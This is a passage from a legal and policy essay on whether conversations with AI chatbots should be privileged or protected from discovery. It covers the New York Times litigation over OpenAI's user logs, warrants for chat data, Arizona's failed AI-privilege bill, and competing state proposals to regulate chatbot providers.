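In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, refused to make OpenAI keep every log. She asked instead whether the company could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or remove identifying details from them. OpenAI answered that users had asked for the deletions and that privacy laws around the world provided for such requests. By May it still had not said whether it would set anything aside without an order. On May 13, Wang ordered it to preserve from then on all the logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

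Sam Altman, who has also called for an "AI privilege", wrote that the plaintiffs' request "sets a bad precedent". OpenAI took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge who reviews Wang's rulings, and he rejected it on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reported that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some probably would, but people also delete chats about a miscarriage or a debt, and no such user was in the courtroom to tell Stein that.

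Wang later ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats, effective September 26, 2025, but the company had to keep what it had already saved. For more than four months, the order had overridden users' precautions, such as deleting a chat or using a temporary one.

### The dispute over the sample

The news organisations still needed access to the preserved logs. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million. The sample came from chats that OpenAI had retained, and OpenAI began removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from it.

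In October 2025 the news organisations asked for the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations connected with the plaintiffs' work, which it proposed to find by searching for agreed terms and for strings of words that matched the plaintiffs' texts. For the rest, it would use classifiers to count how often people used ChatGPT for different purposes, so that nobody outside the company had to read those conversations. In its objection to the judge, OpenAI (2025) cited the plaintiffs' own estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, would be relevant to their claims.

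The plaintiffs replied that their experts needed the full sample to work out, among other things, how often people asked ChatGPT about the news. They also worried that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), they pointed out that their lawyers and experts had followed the case's confidentiality rules for two years.

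On November 7 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She wrote that it had not explained why its removal of identifying details and the court's protective order were inadequate. She also cited a California case in which music publishers had obtained a sample of 5 million records from Anthropic. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily, but Wang stood by her order in December. She added that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' work were relevant, because OpenAI was relying on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, and that defence depended partly on what else people did with ChatGPT. This is a good answer to the figure of 1,200, since a company that defends itself by describing how most people use its product can expect its opponents to want to check that description.

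Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. OpenAI's best precedent was *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court faulted a trial judge for ordering the release of thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting it to the relevant ones. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls were wiretapped, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business (quoted in a later motion by the News Plaintiffs, 2026). This reasoning resembles that of the third-party doctrine. Stein also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

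But he was reviewing Wang's decision only for clear error. According to the law firm Jones Walker, which quotes his ruling, he found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. That finding leaves open whether a better balance was possible.

### What the safeguards protect

The court relied on three safeguards. The sample contained 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, and OpenAI removed identifying details. The protective order gave access only to the plaintiffs' lawyers and expert analysts, who could not disclose the material without permission or use it commercially.

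OpenAI's most vivid argument cited America Online's mistake in 2006, when it published the searches of 650,000 users without their names and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them. But America Online had released its data to everyone. The plaintiffs' lawyers would have had little reason to identify ChatGPT users, and Bloomberg Law reported that Ryan Kriger, a former federal privacy lawyer, could not imagine them trying.

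OpenAI's other argument is harder to answer. Its process removed names and account numbers but was not designed to remove private facts, such as medical details, finances or immigration status, so these could remain in the chats.

The first version of the sample showed how hard it would be to remove everything private. OpenAI delivered it on December 15, 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and on January 22 OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. The plaintiffs suspect obstruction, but even a company acting in good faith would have trouble, because the details that make a conversation private are often the ones an analyst needs to understand it.

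In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to turn over 88 million anonymised conversations on top of the 20 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described them as recently discovered. These conversations dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

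On July 9 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They say more than a million of the conversations they had selected for the sample disappeared before OpenAI delivered it, and that OpenAI substituted others. They also allege that by June 2023 OpenAI had removed personal details from 78 million conversations for internal tests, yet it later told the court that preparing 20 million would be burdensome. In November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

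### Who speaks for the users

The law expects a therapist to claim privilege on a patient's behalf, as Karen Beyer, who was not being sued herself, did for Mary Lu Redmond. ChatGPT's users had no privilege for OpenAI to claim. OpenAI was also the defendant, so if the logs showed widespread copying, withholding conversations on privacy grounds would help its own defence.

Several of OpenAI's arguments were right, but judges have reason to discount arguments that serve the speaker's own interests. Wang wondered why the company would remove identifying details from the entire sample if it had never intended to hand the sample over. She wrote that the possible explanations, including that it was a discovery tactic, did not "bode well for OpenAI". Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law that the company's privacy argument was reasonable as public relations but not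 as a legal response. Users with excellent reasons for secrecy therefore depended on OpenAI to argue for them, even though its motives were in doubt.

The company's interests can also change during a case. The plaintiffs have asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample in its defence. If the court refuses, OpenAI could use the conversations to show that ChatGPT's ordinary uses are harmless, even though it had objected to anyone reading them.

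The *Times* was in a better position to protect its own chats. Its staff had used OpenAI's models through an internal tool, and OpenAI demanded the logs. The *Times* invoked reporters' privilege, among other objections, and Wang declined to order it to hand them over. OpenAI asked why private information deserved protection when *Times* employees had typed it but not when "innocent third parties" had. This is partly because the law gives some protection to journalists' work. The *Times* was also a party to the case, with lawyers who knew what was in the logs. In some of the 20 million conversations, people were probably preparing to meet a lawyer, and they cannot claim privilege over those chats if they do not know that anyone has asked for them.

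OpenAI cited an older appeals-court decision stating that the job of protecting people absent from a case "rests heavily upon the shoulders of the trial judge". To help with that job, the judge could appoint an independent lawyer, paid by the parties, to represent the users, check a sample of the redactions and argue about them. The same lawyer could supervise OpenAI's searches, so that the plaintiffs would not have to trust OpenAI to find the evidence against itself.

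Notifying users is harder. OpenAI could email them before removing their names, but letting them opt out would distort the sample, since people with something to hide would be the most likely to do so. A general notice with a way to raise objections would at least let the court hear what users feared. ChatGPT's users got only a protective order, which HIPAA accepts as an alternative to notice when a lawyer subpoenas medical records.

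### Hospital records without names

In 2004 a federal appeals court in Chicago had to decide how much privacy remains in a medical record without the patient's name. Doctors were challenging the Partial-Birth Abortion Ban Act in New York. One of them, Cassing Hammond, was also going to testify as an expert, and the Justice Department subpoenaed Northwestern Memorial Hospital for the records of about 45 of his patients. The department agreed that the hospital could first remove all identifying information.

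Illinois law protected even redacted records, but a state privilege does not apply to a federal claim. The trial judge had created a new federal privilege for abortion records, which the appeals court rejected in *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004). Judge Richard Posner explained that other records, such as those of AIDS patients, were just as sensitive, so judges who protected records one condition at a time would draw arbitrary lines. A court that tried to create a privilege for only the most sensitive conversations with an assistant would face the same problem.

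The hospital won anyway. Federal rules let a judge block a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and Posner counted the patients' distress as part of the burden. He gave several reasons:

- The women would doubt that redaction could hide them. An acquaintance or a skilful "Googler" might combine details of their medical and sexual histories and expose them to threats.
- Reading the records would invade their privacy even if nobody could ever identify them. Posner compared this to strangers in a foreign country downloading nude pictures of a woman whose name they do not know.
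- Patients with sensitive conditions might go to another hospital if this one could not protect their records.
- The government could not explain what it hoped to learn. The judges pressed its lawyer repeatedly and "drew a blank".

Posner's third reason is utilitarian, but the comparison with the pictures is about dignity, and it shows why removing names cannot fully answer a complaint of that kind. The woman in the picture has lost control over who sees her body, just as a patient has lost control over who reads about her abortion. Someone who told ChatGPT about an affair could make the same complaint about a lawyer who reads the story without knowing whose it is.

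Judge Daniel Manion dissented on this point. He argued that HIPAA's rules no longer treat a record as private once a hospital removes the eighteen kinds of identifier they list. He added that a protective order would keep the records out of public view, and that the women probably did not know the government wanted their records. Manion was right about HIPAA, but his argument from the women's ignorance is weak, because people can be harmed by an invasion of privacy they don't know about, such as a hidden camera in a changing room.

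Anonymity does make the wrong less serious, because it protects people from the consequences they usually fear most, such as a spouse or an employer learning what they said. Posner's comparison to a stranger looking at the picture also fits a lawyer who reads a conversation about an affair much better than it fits a program that checks the same conversation for sentences from the *Times* and reports only a number. OpenAI's proposal would have limited most of the sample to something like this automated check.

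Posner had criticised the government for not trying a similar approach, writing that one would have expected it to ask the hospital for statistics if it really wanted to know whether the procedure was ever medically necessary. By his reasoning, Wang could have ordered OpenAI to produce the few hundred relevant conversations in full and have a neutral expert compile statistics on the rest.

But Posner might also have ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, because he did not think privacy always outweighed evidence. The government had no convincing use for Hammond's records, whereas the news organisations could say exactly what they were looking for, and ChatGPT's answers are the best evidence of what ChatGPT repeated. The hospital was also a more credible representative of its patients than OpenAI is of its users. It was not a party to the New York case, and because it wanted to keep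 its patients' trust, it shared much of their interest in secrecy.

*Northwestern* is useful to AI users because the decision did not depend on a privilege. Any federal judge can already weigh the privacy of people outside a lawsuit against the evidentiary value of what they wrote. But as with Canada's partial privilege, users can't be certain in advance how a judge will rule.

### Subpoenas, warrants and searches for a phrase

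Most people who want chat records need only one user's, and in a civil case the simplest way to get them is to demand them from that user. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a lawsuit over social-media addiction and mental-health problems that a teenager, whom the court papers call R.K.C., brought against four companies: Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one conversation, he had asked what his father meant by asking what would make him happy if a million-dollar settlement didn't.

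He settled with three of the companies and dropped the claim against Meta. One of his lawyers said the messages did not affect the outcome. Under a privilege with a narrow patient-litigant exception, the companies could have seen what he told ChatGPT about his mental health, but his question about the money would have been harder to get.

A litigant can also subpoena the provider, as Recchio's opponents did. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that store electronic communications from giving the contents to private litigants without the user's consent. Whether the Act covers chat logs is unsettled, and OpenAI failed to persuade the judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation that it does. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford thinks the Act does cover them. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, she reasons that courts have treated what people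 type into search engines and web forms as communications for more than twenty years, even though a computer is at the other end.

If Pfefferkorn is right, the police need a warrant to get the text of a conversation from a provider. Federal agents seem to have assumed so. A Homeland Security agent in Maine cited the Act in an application for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's assistant.

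OpenAI requires a warrant from American police only for the content of conversations, and a subpoena can be enough for other account information. The company will preserve an account's data for 90 days at the police's request, and for another 90 if they ask again, so a user who deletes a chat during an investigation may be too late. Users in most of Europe deal with an Irish subsidiary, which requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law. xAI's policy is looser. It mentions a subpoena, a court order or a warrant but doesn't specify which xAI requires for content.

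OpenAI's policy of telling users about government demands does not cover demands from private litigants. A suspect in a criminal investigation may therefore get a warning that users who were not parties to the copyright case did not get.

The warrant from Maine was unusual because the agents did not know who the suspect was. They knew a prompt he had entered and the reply he had received, and wanted OpenAI to find the account. A company that can find one person this way can probably also list everyone who typed a certain phrase. Pfefferkorn calls a demand for such a list a *reverse prompt warrant*. If police investigating a poisoning demanded a list of everyone who had asked about a particular drug, it might include the killer, along with nursing students and frightened parents.

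The law professor Paul Ohm argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorise searches of this kind and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment. OpenAI's policy also requires the police to identify the accounts they want. But a company can change its policy, and Google's experience suggests that such requests can multiply quickly. After Google began answering warrants for location data on every phone near a crime scene, these warrants came to make up more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

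A reverse warrant would raise the same problem for a privilege as the copyright case. The provider would have to search the conversations before anyone knew whose they were, so the users could not object in time. A statute could require a judge to approve the exact search phrase and limit the number of accounts. It could also bar the police from learning any names until a neutral reviewer had removed the obviously innocent users.

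### How often it happens

A *Washington Post* review in August 2026 found chatbot conversations cited in twelve public court cases over the previous two years, according to TechSpot. The real number is probably higher, because much of what investigators and lawyers collect never becomes public. Police often find conversations on a suspect's phone, so they don't need to ask the provider. A provider may also volunteer them, as OpenAI did in a Florida stalking case that ended in a guilty plea in August 2026.

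OpenAI reports that it disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Pfefferkorn considers the number of demands tiny for a company whose weekly users make up more than a tenth of the world's population. The government is therefore very unlikely to ask OpenAI for a typical user's chats. But these figures cover only government requests to one company, and leave out the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to give the news organisations.

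## Arizona's one-sentence bill and the argument over an AI privilege

Sam Altman discussed an "AI privilege" before the fight over deleted chats began. In 2024, while promoting an AI health coach, he told *The Atlantic* that society might "decide there's some version of AI privilege", as Business Insider reported. In June 2025, about three weeks after Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep the chats its users had deleted, he argued in a post quoted by Roth and Wexler that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". In a July podcast interview, he said that young people especially used ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, according to The Daily Star's *ChatGPT chats lack legal protection, warns Sam Altman*.

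Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, set out the proposal more fully that September. He wrote that society has decided to give extra protection to what people tell doctors and lawyers, and that conversations with AI need the same level of protection. He said OpenAI was arguing for this with policymakers. He also expected exceptions, with automated systems looking for serious misuse and people possibly reviewing the worst cases, such as threats to someone's life or plans for a massive cyberattack. If a user under 18 was thinking about suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

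These exceptions all concern when OpenAI may look at a conversation or pass it on, whereas a privilege controls when a court may demand it. Altman also did not offer to give up training on the conversations or any other secondary use of them. A legislature that liked his idea would have had to work out most of the rule itself.

### House Bill 2410

Alexander Kolodin, a Republican lawyer in Arizona's House of Representatives, proposed creating an AI privilege in one sentence. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a person's communication with an artificial intelligence privileged if the person would have had a privilege "had the person sought the advice from a human professional". The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists the existing privileges that the bill would have extended to AI, which cover communications with lawyers,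 doctors, clergy and behavioural-health professionals.

Kolodin gave two reasons, as reported in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace* (Sievers, 2026). First, people get the best medical or legal advice only if they can describe all the facts, including "things that they didn't even know that they had done wrong". This is the utilitarian rationale, and the point about unknowing wrongdoing is a good answer to Bentham, who assumed that clients know whether they are guilty. Second, AI changes too fast for a part-time legislature to regulate, so a short statute would let the courts develop the details.

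These reasons do not fit together well. Kolodin's first reason assumes that candour depends on people knowing that they are protected. If so, leaving the details to later cases gives up much of the benefit, because the courts might take ten years to work out what the privilege covers, and people have to decide what to tell an assistant before then.

The bill had four co-sponsors, one of them a Democrat. A House committee approved it 6–0 on February 12, and the full House passed it 53–4 on February 23. The Senate's judiciary committee held the bill on March 11 without voting on it, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from June 14.

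No other state seems to have come as close to enacting an AI privilege. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, count 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, plus three federal proposals. They sort the main provisions under headings such as disclosure, age checks, advertising and limits on sharing data, but have no heading for privilege. Their tracker leaves out bills that don't expressly deal with chatbots, including Kolodin's, so a similar bill could exist elsewhere.

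### A father's conversation

Suppose Arizona had enacted the bill. A father in Phoenix is fighting his ex-wife for custody of their seven-year-old daughter. Late one night he tells an AI assistant that he has been drinking heavily since the separation, and that last Tuesday he drove his daughter to school while still drunk from the night before. He asks whether his shaking hands are a sign of withdrawal and whether the judge could take his daughter away because of Tuesday. Finally he writes that he feels like a failure and asks the assistant to keep him company until he can sleep. His ex-wife's lawyer demands the log of the whole conversation.

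To apply the bill, a judge would have to imagine the father talking to a professional, and then decide which one.

| What he wrote | Whom he might have asked instead | Is it privileged? |
|---|---|---|
| His question about shaking hands | A doctor | Probably, since he wanted medical advice |
| His question about losing his daughter | A lawyer | Probably, since he wanted legal advice |
| His request for company | A therapist or a friend | Yes if the judge imagines a therapist, no if the judge imagines a friend |
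| His account of driving drunk | Any of them | Unclear, because he mentioned it before he asked for anything |

The father's lawyer would argue that the privilege covers everything, because a therapist would have heard all of it in one session. The ex-wife's lawyer would argue that he wanted advice only twice and was otherwise talking to himself. Either reading fits the text. Courts rarely have this problem with human professionals, because someone who makes an appointment with a lawyer has already shown that he wants a lawyer's help.

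The two sides would also argue over whether it matters that the father accepted the provider's terms. He could say that an imaginary doctor has no terms of service, so the real company's terms don't matter. A judge who agreed with the confidentiality ruling in *Heppner* might answer that no privilege covers what a person says in front of a third party.

The bill also did not define "an artificial intelligence", so an opposing lawyer could argue that a simple chatbot is not intelligent enough to count, even though people might confide as much in it as in ChatGPT. *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Stiefel, 2019) traces therapy-like chatbots back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that looked for keywords and answered with stock phrases. The designers of Woebot, a later mental-health chatbot, described it as something like a "choose your own adventure self-help book".

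### Holder, exceptions and the provider's own use

The father would presumably hold the privilege, as the International Center for Law & Economics assumes a user would. The center also asks whether a provider should merely keep the records or should have to claim the privilege for the user. Kolodin's bill had no rule on this. If the ex-wife's lawyer subpoenaed the company and it complied without telling the father, he might not find out until someone read his words aloud in court.

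Someone whom the opposing lawyer asked directly would still have to know that he could refuse to answer. In *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, Vyas (2026) describes how this could go wrong for people without lawyers in a federal civil case. The opposing lawyer asks under oath whether they consulted ChatGPT, they say yes, and the lawyer demands the log. They have thirty days to object and must know which objection to make. Vyas is discussing work-product protection, but Kolodin's privilege would have had the same weakness, and many of the people it was meant to help have no lawyer.

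The bill protected only people who "would have been entitled" to a privilege with a human, so a person who fell within an exception to that privilege would get no protection. Applying the exceptions could still be difficult. Arizona's behavioural-health privilege, for example, does not apply when the client's condition shows a clear and imminent danger to the client or others. A therapist can assess that danger while talking to the client, but if the client had confided in an assistant, a judge might have to assess it months later from a log. A judge would also have to decide whether a parent who asks for custody has put his own health in issue, as patients do when they sue over an injury.

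A more serious problem is that the bill would have given the father a therapist's privilege without imposing a therapist's duties on anyone. A therapist who heard about the drive to school could press him to get treatment and stop driving, and might have to consider reporting a danger to the child. His daughter would be the most likely to suffer, because the judge needs to know whether he drives her while drunk.

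The bill also did not limit what the provider could do with the conversation. The company could train a model on the father's confession, or use it to show him advertisements for a rehabilitation clinic, while the judge deciding where his daughter should live could not read it. The International Center for Law & Economics finds it hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the company examines them for its own commercial purposes. This is even harder to justify on the dignitary and relational views, under which the company's use of the confession is objectionable as well as the court's.

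The best argument for the bill is that a richer man could have said all of this to a psychiatrist and a lawyer the next morning, and both conversations would have been privileged. Vyas cites an estimate that 92 percent of low-income Americans' substantial civil legal needs go unmet. The bill would have reduced that inequality in court, though the father would still have had no psychiatrist or lawyer.

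### Does a privilege need a human relationship?

Robbins had published the main case against such a privilege three months before Kolodin's bill reached its first committee. According to Robbins, privilege law protects relationships, not functions. A calculator can do some of an accountant's work, but nobody wants a privilege for calculators. Robbins also thinks it would be odd to protect software better than a diary, which has no privilege.

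However, courts do not always require a genuine professional relationship. Roth and Wexler point out that clients who confide in someone posing as a lawyer keep the privilege if they reasonably believed the impostor. The law protects these clients because they did nothing careless, even though the impostor has no licence to lose. This is only a partial reply, since the impostor's client thinks he has a lawyer, whereas the father knows he is typing to a machine.

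The diary is a weaker comparison than it first seems, because a diary gives no advice that depends on the writer's honesty. The assistant's answer about shaking hands depends on whether the father admits how much he drinks, and heavy drinkers who stop suddenly can be in real danger. A utilitarian therefore has a reason to protect the conversation that does not apply to the diary, provided that enough people would otherwise hold back. The experiments on candour support that condition only modestly.

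Robbins's objection is strongest on the relational view. A dignitary theorist would care much less about whether the listener was human, but would have trouble explaining why a diary gets no protection.

### Duties and mixed purposes

A legislature could largely remove Robbins's objection that providers owe no enforceable duties. Robbins recommends limits on providers that would come with independent audits, public reports and real remedies for users. A state that enacted these measures could then consider a privilege as well. Kolodin's bill included none of them, so the objection succeeds against that bill.

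The argument about mixed purposes is that people use assistants for everything, and "after-the-fact purpose parsing at internet scale would be unworkable". Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* cites a study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers in which practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up about 77 percent of ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and social or emotional issues. People do use assistants for everything, but a privilege for every conversation would mostly protect routine requests, such as those for cover letters and recipes.

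But in most lawsuits a judge has to sort only the log that someone has demanded, and only if the user claims a privilege and offers some evidence for it. Roth and Wexler expect courts to develop workable lines case by case, and the Texas judge in *Tate* separated protected pages from unprotected ones. This approach would settle what happens to the father's log, but he still wouldn't know while typing which sentences were protected.

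In a case like the *New York Times* lawsuit, however, Robbins is right about the scale. Suppose users had a privilege and 1 percent of the 20 million conversations in the sample contained something it covered. Someone would have had to find those 200,000 conversations before OpenAI could hand over the rest. Classifiers could do some of the searching, but they would make mistakes, and users could not correct those mistakes because nobody had told them about the case.

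### Who would benefit from an AI privilege?

Robbins's most worrying objection is that a privilege would "chiefly insulate providers and their systems from scrutiny". OpenAI has already cited its customers' privacy as a reason not to produce evidence against itself. A privilege would have given it a much stronger reason, and only users could have waived the privilege. Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, told Quartz that companies "always prefer to have rules that shield them from liability".

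A legislature could make the user the only holder of the privilege and add an exception for lawsuits over the provider's own conduct, as the Tumbler Ridge litigation suggests. But a broad exception would also apply to the *Times*'s copyright case and expose the conversations of millions of people who had no part in it. The exception could be limited to lawsuits brought by the user, the user's estate or someone injured as a result of the conversation. In other cases, statistics from a neutral expert could be enough. Regulators, who Robbins says need to examine how people and models interact, could often work from similar statistics.

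One of Robbins's two smaller points is that people might pass incriminating material through an assistant to make it privileged. This should not work for existing documents, because sending an old letter to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged and Kolodin's bill copied the rules for human professionals. The worry is more realistic for new material. Business partners could plan a questionable deal by asking an assistant a series of legal questions, though the crime-fraud exception would remove the privilege in the worst cases.

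Robbins also argues that AI output can be altered or invented, and that a privilege would hide such problems from scrutiny. This argument seems to work partly against Robbins, because courts lose less by excluding chat logs if the logs are unreliable evidence.

Robbins opposes any general privilege but accepts that legislatures might experiment with narrow protection for therapeutic uses.

### Swire's narrower privilege

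Swire told Quartz that he could imagine a privilege in "limited circumstances", with a "clear announcement" that the chatbot would act as a lawyer or a doctor. He called this a "very different proposal" from treating every interaction "like the most sensitive psychiatric conversation".

The announcement would solve several of the problems in Kolodin's bill. The father would know before he typed anything whether he had a privilege. The service would already have named a professional, so a judge would not have to imagine one. Since the company would have chosen a professional role, the law could fairly require professional duties in return.

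Robbins considers a "legal mode" or "therapy mode" too fragile, because people would relabel ordinary conversations to get the protection. But companies have good reason not to put the label on everything, since saying that a product is acting as a doctor invites malpractice claims and questions about licensing. Stiefel noticed in 2019 that makers of mental-health apps said they offered "support" or "chat" rather than treatment, probably to avoid regulation as medical devices.

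The more likely problem is that hardly any company would make the announcement, or be allowed to. Vyas gives the example of DoNotPay, a start-up that wanted a person contesting a speeding ticket to wear smart glasses and repeat answers that an AI system fed into the person's ear. The company dropped the plan in 2023 after several state bar associations objected that this was practising law without a licence. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association has urged Congress to stop AI systems from presenting themselves as psychologists or therapists. A state that followed this advice could not also have Swire's privilege for therapy unless it created a way for a service to become authorised.

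Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the privacy group EPIC suggested to Quartz that a privilege could protect only vetted models that licensed professionals supervise. The supervisors would owe the duties, so Robbins's objections about relationships and enforcement would lose much of their force. A legislature would still have to decide what vetting means. *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054* (Szoke, Pridgen and Held, 2025) proposes a test for tools used in therapy. Two or more randomised trials, or similarly strong studies, would have to show that a tool works at least as well as an established treatment and does no harm. The tool would also have to work as its designers intended at least 80 percent of the time, and its makers would have to specify which patients they had tested it on. The paper is about treatment, not privilege, but a state could use the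 same test for both.

This would leave out the father, because he used a general-purpose assistant. Vyas's proposal would help him a little, at least in a court that applied the federal rules. Vyas wants to give people who represent themselves the strong protection that lawyers' opinions and legal theories receive, and to include the replies they get from an assistant. If the father had no lawyer, this could protect his question about losing his daughter, but not what he wrote about his shaking hands or his request for company. Judges could also exclude such conversations from trial as unfairly prejudicial, but that would come too late to stop his ex-wife's lawyer from reading the log.

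### Laws that regulate the listener

Other proposals restrict what the company may do and leave courts' powers mostly unchanged. Stiefel proposed one in 2019, six years before Altman's essay. At the time, health-privacy law generally did not cover therapy apps, and consumer law required them only to tell users how they would use the information. Stiefel concluded that the Supreme Court's reasons for recognizing a therapist's privilege in *Jaffee* also supported a law limiting how the apps could use and disclose what people told them.

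Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots, House Bill 452, follows this approach. According to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, it requires the chatbot to disclose that it is not human, restricts advertising in the conversation and the sharing of chat logs for advertising, and limits how the company collects or shares data. These rules apply even to users who never go to court, which is nearly all of them. A privilege would do nothing for a woman who describes her panic attacks to a chatbot and then sees advertisements for sedatives. But a law about mental-health chatbots may not help her either if she was using an ordinary assistant.

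Illinois went further in August 2025. Its Public Act 104-0054 forbids therapists to let AI communicate therapeutically with patients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, even if the patient agrees. AI may help with scheduling and billing, and with notes that a therapist reviews. Patients must give written consent before AI processes recordings or transcripts of their sessions, and they can withdraw that consent later. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

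The consent rule lets patients prevent a transcript from reaching an AI company, which no privilege does. The ban also protects people from bad therapy, whether or not it is confidential. Tobin-Miyaji told Quartz that safety concerns "are not going to go away if there's confidentiality protections in place".

But the ban covers therapeutic communication "in a clinical or professional setting", which probably doesn't describe a man talking to ChatGPT at home. Szoke and colleagues point out that people already use general-purpose models for self-guided therapy. The Illinois law could therefore push some patients from a supervised tool to an unsupervised one with weaker privacy. It would also complicate the example mentioned in connection with *Heppner*, in which a therapist asks a patient to record panic attacks with an assistant between sessions. Szoke and colleagues consider it unclear whether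 the law allows automated check-ins about a patient's mood.

The most detailed alternative is a model bill from three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, wrote it for all chatbots and all users, so the father would not have to show that he had been seeking therapy or legal advice. It would:

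- forbid companies to use chat logs to target advertisements, or to sell the logs, with no exception for a company that goes bankrupt
- require an adult's specific consent before a company trains a model on what the adult typed, and forbid such training on what minors typed
- require a warrant that meets the standard for wiretaps before a government body can compel a company to produce conversations
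- let users who are injured by a violation of the privacy rules sue for $5,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

Accepting general terms of use would not count as consent, and refusing would have to be as easy as agreeing. The bill would also treat any violation of the privacy rules as an injury in itself. This is close to the dignitary view that a company wrongs users when it secretly exploits their confidences, even if they lose no money.

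Some of its other rules are less protective. A company could keep a log for ten years, by which time the father's daughter would be seventeen. The bill would also forbid companies from telling users that their conversations are confidential. This would prevent false reassurance, which Robbins also wants to prevent, but it would apply even to a company that could truthfully say so. It could also make a future privilege harder to claim, because users could hardly argue that they had expected confidentiality.

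A5607, a New Jersey bill based on this model, was introduced on October 5, 2026. EPIC testified for it, and an Assembly committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

The warrant rule may not protect the father's log as a privilege would. It applies to government bodies that demand records from the company, and its drafters describe it as a limit on access by law enforcement. His ex-wife's lawyer might argue that it doesn't apply to a private subpoena, though the father could answer that a court enforcing the subpoena is part of the government. She could avoid the argument by demanding the log from him instead of the company. The model bill guarantees users a complete, downloadable copy of their conversations, so he could not easily claim he was unable to produce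 it.

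## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the confidant's own use of what it was told

Kolodin's bill would have kept courts from reading what people told an assistant but left the company free to make money from it, a freedom human professionals do not have. In 1986 a New York psychiatrist, Robert Willis, learned from a patient that her husband, the financier Sanford Weill, was trying to become head of BankAmerica. Willis bought BankAmerica shares and made about $27,000. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and in 1990 a federal judge let the case go ahead because patients trust psychiatrists to keep such information confidential. Willis later pleaded guilty.

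Willis's patient told him something so that he could treat her, and he used it for his own benefit. Privilege was not at issue because nobody was asking him to testify about her.

### The law against exploiting a secret

Some countries enforce professional secrecy through criminal law. In Germany, doctors and lawyers can go to prison for revealing what a patient or client has told them. Exploiting such a secret commercially is a separate offence, even if they never reveal it. American states rely more on licensing boards and lawsuits.

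Under American agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, an agent may not use a client's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or for anyone else's. If the agent makes money from it, the client can usually claim that money, even if the client lost none. Lawyers have a similar rule, with an exception for the practice of law itself. For example, a lawyer who learns from one client's divorce how a certain judge thinks may use that knowledge for the next client.

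People who are not in an agency relationship may be able to sue for breach of confidence. An English judge set out the usual elements in *Coco v. A.N. Clark (Engineers)* in 1968. The information must be confidential, and the recipient must have received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence and used it without authority. American law instead developed a right to privacy after Warren and Brandeis. One common version of that right requires the defendant to have publicised the secret widely, so it is little help to a patient whose doctor told only their employer. Some American courts have therefore allowed patients to sue for breach of confidence.

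One of the leading cases concerned Warren General Hospital in Ohio, which wanted its bills paid. In 1993 it began sending patients' registration forms, which included names, phone numbers and medical information, to a law firm without asking the patients. The firm looked for patients who might qualify for federal disability benefits, which could help cover what they owed the hospital, and phoned them.

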